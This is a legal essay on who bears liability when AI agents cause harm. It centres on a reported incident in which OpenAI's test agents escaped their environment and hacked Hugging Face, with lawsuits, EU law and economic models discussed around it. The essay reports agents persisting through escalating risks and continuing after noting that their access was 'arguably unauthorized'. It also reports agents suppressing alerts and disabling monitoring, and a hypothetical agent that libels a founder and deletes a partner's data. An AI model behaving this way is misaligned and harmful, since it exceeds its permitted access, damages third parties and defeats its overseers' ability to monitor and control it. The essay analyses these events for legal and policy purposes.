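OpenAI can defend its goal and its choice of safeguards fairly well. A company can only find out how dangerous a model is by letting it try, and society benefits from the answer. OpenAI had also tested the environment and believed it was isolated. But 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and that some took growing risks instead. A claimant would argue that giving persistent agents tasks they may be unable to solve, with no safe way to stop, makes cheating likely.

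The lack of supervision is harder to defend than the decision to turn off refusals, which was necessary to measure the models' abilities. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents with software that reads models' written reasoning and raises an alarm, but it did not use this software in these tests. A monitor that only watches would not have changed the models' abilities, so a claimant could argue that OpenAI could have taken this precaution without affecting the experiment.

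OpenAI also supplied evidence on causation when it wrote that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is close to an admission that supervision would have prevented the harm, but OpenAI has two answers. First, it improved the monitor after the incident using what it learned from the investigation, so the July version might have missed more. Second, an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff let the run continue after a tool raised one. But the second answer would still leave OpenAI careless, for failing to act on an alarm rather than for failing to monitor.

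The resumption of the tests on 7 July is probably the claimant's best point. According to OpenAI's technical report, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. According to its blog post, published the same day, they "should have", which sounds like a breach of duty. Both statements begin "with the benefit of hindsight", and OpenAI's lawyers would insist on that phrase because a court judges care by what a reasonable person would have understood at the time.

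Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, a claimant cannot use improvements OpenAI made after the event to prove that it was negligent. Legislatures adopted such rules so that companies can fix a danger without creating evidence against themselves. A judge may be more willing to admit OpenAI's analysis of what went wrong, because the analysis is not itself a fix.

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, which helps it argue that it could not have foreseen it, but later operators cannot make the same claim. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. Any company that now gives a capable agent a hard goal in a test environment has notice that the agent may get out. These disclosures do not prove that OpenAI should have known before July, but they suggest that the danger came from a common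 way of testing rather than one company's bad luck.

### The lawsuits

The two Californian lawsuits over the hack both seek court orders to change how OpenAI works. Neither lawsuit is an ordinary negligence claim for damages, and Hugging Face is not a claimant in either.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) was the first to sue OpenAI, on 29 September 2026, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused access to them. That would breach section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer-crime law. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

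Section 502 allows the owner of the computer or data to sue for damages, but LASST owned nothing that the agents touched. It therefore relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a claimant use a breach of another statute as the unlawful practice. A private claimant must have lost money or property, and can obtain an injunction but not damages. LASST argues that it meets the loss requirement because it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm.

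To meet the "knowingly" requirement, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". According to OpenAI's published account, some employees knew that agents were misusing an internal service and reaching the internet, but none knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face. LASST's claim that the business practice was unfair depends less on what employees knew. LASST argues that OpenAI made everyone else bear the consequences of its risky decisions, and that a company should not run its business that way. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

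California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November in the same court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

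The state's claim about misleading promises concerns OpenAI's own statements, so the autonomy of its agents is not a defense. An ordinary operator could face a similar claim. If the storage company had advertised that "our staff review every deletion", its customers could base a claim on that statement without proving anything about the agent.

In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the state is asking for fines of $2,500 per violation and for OpenAI to hand over its gains. The fines could grow quickly if each affected system or misleading statement counts as a violation. The state also lists other cases, including agents that entered a repository of Ruby software and agents that took data from Australian government websites.

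OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who pointed to technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions. After *The T.J. Hooper*, the fact that other companies share the problem is a weak defence to a negligence claim. It is a stronger argument for regulating the whole industry instead of suing one company.

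Other states are investigating the hack but have not gone to court over it. Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding information from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter warned that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

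### Can unsafe testing be a public nuisance?

California's other claim is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance. Traditional examples of a nuisance include smoke, noise and blocked roads, but California's Civil Code defines it broadly, as anything that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The attorney general can ask a court to order the defendant to abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger.

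This suits the state because it does not require an injured claimant or an exact sum of losses. The state can argue that everyone with a connected computer now bears the risk of OpenAI's next experiment. It argues in its complaint that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from such tests.

Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond land. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The state had to prove that the companies actually knew of the hazard, which may explain why it now accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI can also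 argue that nothing remains to abate, because it has paused some training, isolated its test environments and extended its monitoring. California can respond that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

The subscription company is unlikely to be liable for public nuisance, because its agent deleted one partner's records, which is a private harm. The claim would be more plausible against an operator whose thousands of agents flooded public websites with requests until the sites failed.

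### Does the EU's AI Act reach a test?

European regulators start from statutory duties, which require providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

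The best legal argument for OpenAI and Anthropic may be that the EU AI Act does not apply to laboratory work. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Some lawyers read this exemption as covering the tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). OpenAI never meant to release the internal prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so that model fits the wording well.

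The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that the test counts as real-world testing because the agents attacked a real company. The Act's definition weighs against this, since it describes a trial that someone deliberately conducts outside the laboratory. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, whose agents copied private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI described only the prototype as "pre-release". If Sol was already on the market, OpenAI's duties as its provider would be unlikely to lapse each time it tested the model again.

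Timing may cause another dispute, because the duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, nearly three weeks after the intrusion.

### California bars the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore covers operators as well as developers. It is in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316 and which came into force on 1 January 2026.

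The section still allows a defendant to dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and present evidence that somebody else was also at fault. An operator may not argue "the agent did it, not us", but it may argue "no reasonable company could have foreseen that an agent would do this". In many cases the same facts support both arguments, so judges will have to stop lawyers from presenting the first as an argument about foreseeability. The best guide is probably whether the defendant talks about its own knowledge and precautions or about the agent's independence.

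Under California's section 1714.46, the photo customers would still have to prove that the storage company was careless, and they would lose if it took every sensible precaution. The section does protect them against the argument that the agent's choice broke the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the lost albums. That argument sometimes works when the wrongdoer is human, because courts may treat a person's free and deliberate act as a new cause.

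LASST argues that OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of the AI that caused the harm "and it is thus responsible", which goes further than the section's wording. The section rules out one defence, but it does not turn an agent's acts into the company's acts or establish the knowledge that a statute requires. If OpenAI says that none of its employees knowingly accessed Hugging Face, it is denying part of LASST's case, not pleading that the AI acted alone. The sentence "our employees didn't know, because the agents did this themselves" makes both points, and the court may have to separate them.

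Another difficulty is that the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff". That wording fits a claim by Hugging Face well, but LASST has to rely on the cost of its diverted work, and the state has to rely on harm to the public.

The rule on other people's fault could matter a great deal. OpenAI might point to the maker of the flawed service, to the users who had left their Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, and to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. If a jury agreed, Hugging Face's own share of the fault would reduce any damages it recovered. But only a person or an entity can have a share, so a jury could not assign 60% of the fault to the agent and reduce Hugging Face's damages by that amount.

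### Criminal intent when nobody chose the target

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is hard to apply to an agent that picks its own victim. Its central offence requires a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. OpenAI's employees intended the agents to break into practice software inside the test, but no human chose Hugging Face, and on the published facts no human intended the agents to enter any outside computer.

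Prosecutors would look to *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers over the early internet. He meant it to show how weak security was without doing any harm. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy, but Morris made it copy itself one time in seven even if the check found one, in case administrators had faked the result. This rate was far too high, and computers at universities and military sites across the country slowed down or crashed.

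Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he intended to cause damage. The statute at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. The federal appeals court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had intended the access, so his mistake about the copying rate was no defence. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

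Under *Morris*, prosecutors need not prove that the defendant intended the damage or picked the computers, which Morris's program found by itself. They must still prove that the defendant intended the access. The court noted that Congress had strengthened this requirement in 1986, from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to protect people who stumble into someone else's files. Morris wrote his program to enter computers where he had no account. Such intent is harder to show for the subscription company, which only typed a sentence about lapsed customers.

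*Morris* covers an operator whose plan includes unauthorised access. Someone who tells an agent to collect competitors' customer lists "by any means" has probably intended a break-in, even without knowing which competitor the agent would choose. An intermediate case is the operator who suspects what the agent is doing and decides not to look. American courts, like Singapore's, treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but the Supreme Court set a high standard in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An operator who leaves outputs unread from habit or to save money does not meet that test. Wilful blindness fits section 502 of California's Penal Code, which requires knowledge, better than it fits the federal Act, which requires intent.

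When the operator is a company, several employees may each know part of the story, so it can be unclear what the company itself knew. At OpenAI, a team saw the message board in May, responders traced an alert to it in June, and the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp its significance. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's knowledge. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intention that no employee had. The problem hardly arises in negligence, because a court can ask why the May team's observation did not reach the people who restarted the tests.

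While inside Hugging Face's systems, one of the agents generated the words "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. If an employee had done the same, prosecutors would have had damning evidence of the guilty mind they need to prove, and the company could have been criminally liable too. Because the law does not recognise an agent as having a mind, the sentence is only evidence of what OpenAI could have read if it had been monitoring.

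English law reaches a similar result for slightly different reasons. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the defendant need not intend to access any particular computer, so choosing no target is not a defence. But the defendant must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. The subscription company could not be guilty of this offence for the deleted records unless a human there knew what the agent was about to do.

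The US Act also allows victims to sue, but not for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so the partner company's claim under the Act would fail if it sued the developer for building a careless agent. The exclusion applies less clearly to an operator, who runs the agent rather than designing it, but the partner would still have to prove intentional access. If nobody intended the break-in, the partner would have a better chance suing for negligence or breach of contract.

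## How would each rule divide the blame for the same harms?

The subscription company gave its agent the goal "win back lapsed subscribers", and the agent libelled a rival's founder, promised a refund that company policy forbids, left older customers out of a special offer and deleted a partner company's records. The table below applies each rule separately, although a real claimant could combine them. Each cell shows who would pay and what the victim would have to prove.

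The editor row assumes a law like Sweden's and a company that has registered an editor. The vicarious liability row is hypothetical, because the UK taskforce and the American Restatement both limit that rule to wrongs by legal persons. The product liability row follows the new EU directive.

| Rule | False claim about the founder | Forbidden refund | Older customers left out | Partner's deleted records |
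|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible editor | The named editor, and the company too for damages. The founder proves that the blog carried a defamatory statement about her. | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Vicarious liability, extended to software | The operator. The founder proves defamation, and that blogging was part of the agent's job. | The operator. The subscriber proves a careless statement, reliance and loss. | The operator, where the law bans age discrimination against customers. They prove that the agent treated them worse because of age. | The operator. The partner proves that a human who did the same would have committed a wrong in the course of the job. |
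| Attribution | Nobody, unless another rule, such as defamation, makes the statement a wrong. | The operator. The subscriber proves that she renewed in return for the promise, or relied on it and lost money. | The operator, where the law bans age discrimination against customers. They prove the unequal treatment. | The operator, if a contract protects the data. The partner proves the breach and its loss. |
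| Product liability | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, because the partner is a company. |
| Operator's own fault | The operator. In the United States, the founder proves defamation and at least negligence. | The operator. The subscriber proves carelessness, reliance and loss. | Usually nobody | The operator, and perhaps the developer. The partner proves a duty, a careless decision, and that proper care would have prevented the loss. |

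In England today, the company could well have to pay all four victims, each on a different ground. The founder would sue for defamation, the subscriber for breach of contract if she renewed in return for the refund, and the partner under any contract that protects its data. The older customers could sue under the Equality Act 2010, which has covered age discrimination against adult customers since 2012. The company could defend the exclusion as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

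### Victims whom a rule leaves out

Product liability does not require carelessness, but it compensates none of these four victims. The directive does not cover a damaged reputation or a lost bargain. The partner did lose data, but the rules do not help companies bring claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*.

Recital 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still lets victims bring national claims based on contract, or on fault unrelated to a defective product. But the directive itself gives the developer of the subscription agent little reason to worry about libels or lost refunds. In England, a developer has more to fear from an ordinary negligence claim.

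The editor rule does not cover the deleted records, because an editor is responsible for what a publication carries to its readers and a command sent to a database has no readers. It does not cover the refund promise either, because the promise went to one person by email and breaking a promise is not a press offence.

Attribution gives a stranger such as the founder someone to sue, but the stranger still needs legal grounds to win. The publishers who sued Google in Munich were also strangers, and they won because German law already protected businesses against false claims of that kind.

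Whichever row of the table applies, the older customers may never learn of the offer, and one who does may have lost only $15. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, Shavell (2005) explains that a victim sues only if the loss exceeds the cost of suing, however much good the threat of a lawsuit would do. For wrongs that often escape detection, Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages, so that if victims catch a wrongdoer one time in four, the damages are four times the harm. Another remedy is to let a public authority act, because it can look for a pattern across all customers that no single customer can see.

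### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Shavell's basic model has three quantities: the amount *x* that the potential wrongdoer spends on care, the probability *p(x)* of an accident, which falls as care rises, and the harm *h*. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the wrongdoer pays for both care and harm, so it has an incentive to choose the best level. Under a fault rule, it pays for the harm only if it spent less on care than the court requires. If the court sets the requirement at the best level, the wrongdoer will meet it and won't have to pay for the harm. The two rules therefore lead to the same care, but under a fault rule the court must also work out the best level of care.

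Both the operator and the developer of an AI agent can take precautions. Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions a year and that one in 10,000 causes a stranger a $20,000 loss. That makes ten losses, or $200,000 a year. The operator can halve the harm by checking the agent's actions, which costs $30,000 a year. The developer can also halve it by improving the agent, at a cost of $10,000 per operator. The total cost is $200,000 if neither does anything, $130,000 with the checks alone, and $110,000 with the developer's fix alone. With both, the harm falls to $50,000 and the precautions cost $40,000, for a total of $90,000.

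If nobody is liable, neither the operator nor the developer has a financial reason to act. Vicarious liability and attribution put the loss on the operator, who buys the checks, but the developer has no reason of its own to make the fix. Strict product liability, where it applies, puts the loss on the developer, who makes the fix, but the operator skips the checks. Each of these liability rules on its own leaves one worthwhile precaution undone, and the total stays at $130,000 or $110,000. The editor rule would at best lead to checks on blog posts.

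If the developer and operator split the loss equally, the operator will still skip its checks. Once the developer has made its fix, those checks would cost $30,000 and save another $50,000, but an operator who bears half the loss gains only $25,000 from them. Shavell shows that this happens generally when two parties share strict liability and act separately, because each bears only part of the harm that its own care would prevent. In this example, a court could get both parties to take precautions by putting between 60% and 80% of every loss on the operator and the rest on the developer, but it would need to know these figures to find that range.

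A fault rule for both the operator and the developer does better in theory. If courts expect the operator to check and the developer to make the fix, each can avoid liability by doing its part, and each risks paying for the whole loss if it alone is careless. The total then falls to $90,000, and the victims bear the remaining $50,000 of harm. Strict liability for the developer combined with fault liability for the operator can also lead to both precautions, and it compensates the victims. The EU directive and ordinary negligence law together produce roughly this combination, but only for the harms the directive covers.

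The fault rule can fail because victims can't prove that skipping the checks caused their harm. The checks catch half of the harmful actions, so the chance that they would have saved any particular victim is 50%. Each victim has to show that the chance was more than 50%, so they all lose their cases, and an operator that skipped the checks pays nothing for losses it could have halved.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice, where some courts compensate a patient for the lost chance of a better result. Each victim would receive the full loss multiplied by the probability that carelessness caused it, which comes to $10,000 here. Once the developer has made its fix, five victims a year would cost a careless operator $50,000, which is more than the checks cost. Shavell reaches the same conclusion about damages in proportion to probability, if courts can estimate the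 probability. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused a claim of this kind from a cancer patient whose late diagnosis had reduced his chance of recovery, so English victims may struggle to win damages if the probability that a missing check caused their harm is 50% or less.

### How much should the agent do?

An operator also chooses how much work to give its agent. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) argued that a fault rule controls how carefully people act but not how often, because a person who takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

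Suppose the cost of both precautions rises in proportion to the number of actions, so that together they cost 40 cents an action. The remaining harm costs another 50 cents. Sending an email worth 60 cents to the company therefore costs society 90 cents. Under a fault rule, the company sends it because it pays only 40 cents and strangers bear the rest. Under strict liability, it would pay all 90 cents and would not send the email. A judge in a negligence case may ask whether anyone checked the emails, but will rarely ask whether 100,000 emails were too many.

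Strict liability also encourages kinds of care that a court cannot observe, such as Shavell's example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. With an AI agent, a court might be unable to tell whether the employee who clicked "approve" had read the text. A company that pays for every harmful post still has a reason to make sure employees read posts before approving them.

The drawback is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. This matters for the subscriber, who might have asked whether the refund offer was genuine, but hardly for the founder, who could do nothing to avoid the libel. Customers who know that a company's agent makes false promises can also refuse to buy from it or insist on a lower price. The founder and the partner's own customers can do neither. The economic case for liability is therefore strongest where the victim is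 a stranger to the company, which is also where attribution is weakest.

### What an indemnity contract changes

Alan Sykes argued in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) that if a worker can pay any judgment and contracts cost almost nothing, it makes little difference whether the law holds the worker or the employer liable, because the two will agree to divide the loss in whatever way suits them best. They could do this with an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone else's loss. The same reasoning applies to a developer and an operator.

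In the example, suppose the law makes the operator liable and the developer promises to reimburse it for everything. The developer then makes its fix and the operator drops its checks, so the total falls from $130,000 to $110,000. If the law instead makes the developer liable, but the developer's standard terms require the operator to reimburse everything, the total rises from $110,000 to $130,000. A better contract would have the developer reimburse only operators that kept their checks running. The operator would then pay $30,000 for the checks to avoid facing $100,000 of losses, and the total would fall to $90,000.

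That contract saves $20,000 to $40,000 a year compared with the alternatives, so it is worth writing only if negotiating and monitoring it cost less than that. Two large companies could negotiate such a contract, but a small business that accepts a developer's terms with one click is bound by those terms.

An indemnity also has to be worth enforcing. Employers often have a legal right to recover damages from the employee who caused them, but Sykes reports that they very rarely use it, because suing an employee can cost more than the employee can pay. A developer that holds indemnities from thousands of small operators could face a similar problem. Victims can still sue whoever the law makes liable, so these contracts hurt them only if that party needs the reimbursement to pay them and never receives it.

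### Who can pay?

An AI agent is an extreme case of what Sykes calls an insolvent agent, a worker who cannot pay the judgments against them. It owns nothing, and unlike a worker it has no wages to dock and no job to lose. Liability therefore works only if it falls on someone who can pay and can change how the agent behaves. Sykes found that employers can control workers fairly easily when they can observe the work cheaply. Logs can make software easier to observe than most employees, which strengthens the case for making the operator liable.

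The argument fails if the operator has little money. If it has only $20,000 and is liable for every loss, its first accident would take everything. Without the checks, it expects ten accidents a year, so at least one is almost certain. The checks would cut the expected number to five, but the chance of at least one would still be above 99%. They would therefore reduce the operator's own expected loss by only about $130 a year, and they cost $30,000, which it doesn't have. Even with the developer's fix, the checks would save the operator only about $1,500 a year.

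A fault rule would not lead this operator to run the checks either, since the most it can lose is still less than their price. If it had $40,000, it would act differently under the two rules. Under a fault rule, it could pay $30,000 for the checks and be sure of keeping the other $10,000. Under strict liability, it would almost certainly lose that $10,000 too, so it would gain nothing from being careful. This follows from Shavell's finding that a fault rule still gives people a reason to take care when they are somewhat too poor to pay for the harm, while strict liability weakens as soon as assets fall below the harm.

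Companies can deliberately limit the assets available to pay victims. Sykes explains that if only the worker is liable, an employer and a worker with few assets are jointly better off than if the worker could pay, because the victims bear the difference. Similarly, if a company set up a subsidiary with $20,000 to run its agent, victims would bear at least $180,000 of the $200,000 yearly harm, and the parent company would keep the profits. Attribution doesn't prevent this, because it treats the agent's acts as the subsidiary's.

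Shavell would address limited assets by making someone else liable as well, if that person can influence the risk. A developer can refuse to serve operators who run its agent without checks, or build the checks in and charge for them. But adding defendants adds lawsuits, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. Making a homeowner liable for a delivery truck's accident would hardly be worthwhile, for example, because the homeowner has so little influence over how the driver drives.

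### The person nearest the machine

The homeowner's position resembles that of an employee whose company has put them in charge of an agent they cannot really control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what may happen next. A human who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "operator" to mean the person at the controls, such as a pilot, not the company that runs the system.

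One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Control room staff shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The instruments did not directly show the water level in the tanks that mattered, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the trouble. Newspapers still reported human error as the main cause. The official inquiry described deeper problems with the plant but found that the equipment had been good enough, "except for human failures".

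The closest case to an AI agent is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over, was looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

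The driver was partly to blame, and Elish does not argue that people in that position never are. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works, and pilots pay less attention as automation increases. The operator's checks in the example have the same weakness. At $30 an hour, $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of reading, or 36 seconds for each action. The reviewer would see a harmful action about once every 100 hours. A reviewer who caught half of them would be doing the job well, but would still approve five, each costing strangers $20,000.

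Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, but the law on AI agents can encourage the same result. A company is vicariously liable for its staff but not for its software, so a victim who cannot prove that the company itself was careless has a reason to accuse the reviewer or the marketing manager who launched the agent. Even if the victim does this only to reach the company's money, the court still examines the employee's conduct, and a company that loses such a case may well dismiss the employee.

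Responsible-editor rules carry a greater risk, because they name the person in advance and rule out ignorance as a defence. An employee with the title of editor may be unable to stop a post and may have no more than $20,000 in savings. The employee may also not understand what the role involves, whereas the sitting editors of imperial Germany knew what they had agreed to. Threatening such an employee achieves little, and if the editor's liability replaces the company's, the company has a reason to spend less on checks.

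There are still reasons to name someone. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh also shows how little a victim can do when nobody can be found. Shavell argues that criminal penalties can work where damages do not, because someone with no money may still be careful for fear of prison. That applies to the owner of a shell company as much as to an editor, and the owner usually has more power over the agent.

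Blame does not always fall on the person closest to the harm. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several cancer patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The machine's display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians had no way of knowing about the overdose. Victims sued the manufacturer, and months of inquiry traced the error to the software. A person reviewing an AI agent's actions would have a similar defence if they could show a court how the company's approval screen worked, how many actions it displayed in an hour and what it left out.

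## Should a statute name the person responsible for an agent?

A victim who sues over an AI agent today has to work out which company to blame and under which rule. A legislature could settle this in advance by naming the person responsible, as Britain's Parliament has done for self-driving cars.

### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling them or watching the road. Each type of vehicle needs government authorisation, and a public register must name the "authorised self-driving entity" that has general responsibility for keeping those vehicles fit to drive themselves. The entity will usually be a company and must have a good reputation and sound finances.

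Vehicles that will make whole journeys with nobody on board ready to take over also need a licensed operator. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the operator looks after everything except the driving, such as roadworthiness and breakdowns.

A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light, that person commits no offence. They can still be guilty of being drunk or having no licence, because the immunity covers only the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and they do not do so within the allotted time. Even then, they keep it if the offence happens because the car fails to meet the requirement to cope safely with an unresponsive user.

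The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car the user leaves parked illegally. It also doesn't cover users who tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself outside its authorised area. In court, the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out.

Someone who only picks the destination for a fully driverless car has even less to do. But anyone who uses such a car on a public road without a licensed operator overseeing the journey commits an offence, unless they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that there was no such operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

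*Automated vehicles* (2022), the 2022 text of the first part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, sets out a separate rule for compensation, in force since April 2021. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to property. The victim need not prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. Payments for property are capped, and victims who were partly to blame receive less. The insurer can then claim the money from anyone else who is liable, such as a manufacturer. If the owner made software changes that the policy prohibits, the insurer must still pay a stranger whom the car hits, but may recover the money from the owner.

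The 2024 Act became law on 20 May 2024, but CMS expects full implementation only in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The Act's rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). London's first robotaxi service did not use these permits. Its cars have private hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). No court has therefore had to apply the new immunity.

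The Act's division of responsibility would partly suit AI agents. The self-driving entity resembles a developer, the licensed operator resembles a company that runs an agent, and the person who picks a destination resembles a customer who types a request into somebody else's agent. The subscription company differs from that customer because it chose the agent's tools as well as its goal. The rule about taking over would be easy to copy. Under a similar rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have lost any immunity by telling the agent to respond without asking.

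Other parts of the scheme work only because cars are easy to trace and do one job, so the government can compare them with a careful and competent human driver. An agent may both write articles and delete files, and it is hard to imagine one test for both. A licensing rule on this model would also criminalise hobbyists who run open-source agents. Under the 2018 rule, the insurer pays only for injuries and damaged property, so copying it would not help the founder whom the subscription agent libelled.

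### Making the operator pay without fault

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on liability for AI and attached its own draft, which named the operator as the person responsible. The operator of a "high-risk" AI system would have been liable without fault and would have had to carry insurance. The draft capped liability at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that led to a provable financial loss. The operator could not have avoided liability by arguing that it had taken care or that the AI had acted autonomously.

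For all other systems, the draft made the operator liable unless it could prove that it was not at fault. To do that, it would normally have had to show that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed available updates. An operator who never looked at its agent's outputs would have struggled to prove that it had monitored them, unless software had done so on its behalf. The operator would also have had to pay for harm caused by an outsider who interfered with the agent, if that outsider was untraceable or had no money.

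The Parliament's draft defined operators to include private individuals and had no exception for open-source software. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to prove that they monitored the agent, which their own account makes difficult. Shambaugh would still have had to find the operator and prove a financial loss. A small company would have needed insurance only if its agent counted as high-risk, but any operator would have needed records of its monitoring.

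The Commission chose a weaker rule. Its AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022, named nobody in advance and left victims to prove fault, but it made causation easier to prove. If a victim proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, a court could presume that it had. The victims in the earlier example lose because the skipped checks would have caught only half of all harmful actions. The directive would have helped them by requiring the operator to disprove the link.

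For AI systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if a court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. It applied to people who used AI outside their work only if they had materially interfered with how the system ran, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. A hobbyist who launched an open-source agent and left it alone could have argued that neither condition was met. Small companies would have had few new costs beyond keeping evidence of the care they took.

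The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which does not name companies that merely run an agent among those liable.

### Making the developer pay

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It has one Republican supporter, and its wording may change. If liability depends on the action alone, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Hugging Face would then have had a fairly simple claim against OpenAI, whose agents attacked it without instructions from anyone.

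If a statute made developers liable, small operators would pay nothing directly, but developers would probably raise their prices to cover the cost. As with strict product liability, operators who never had to pay would have less reason to be careful.

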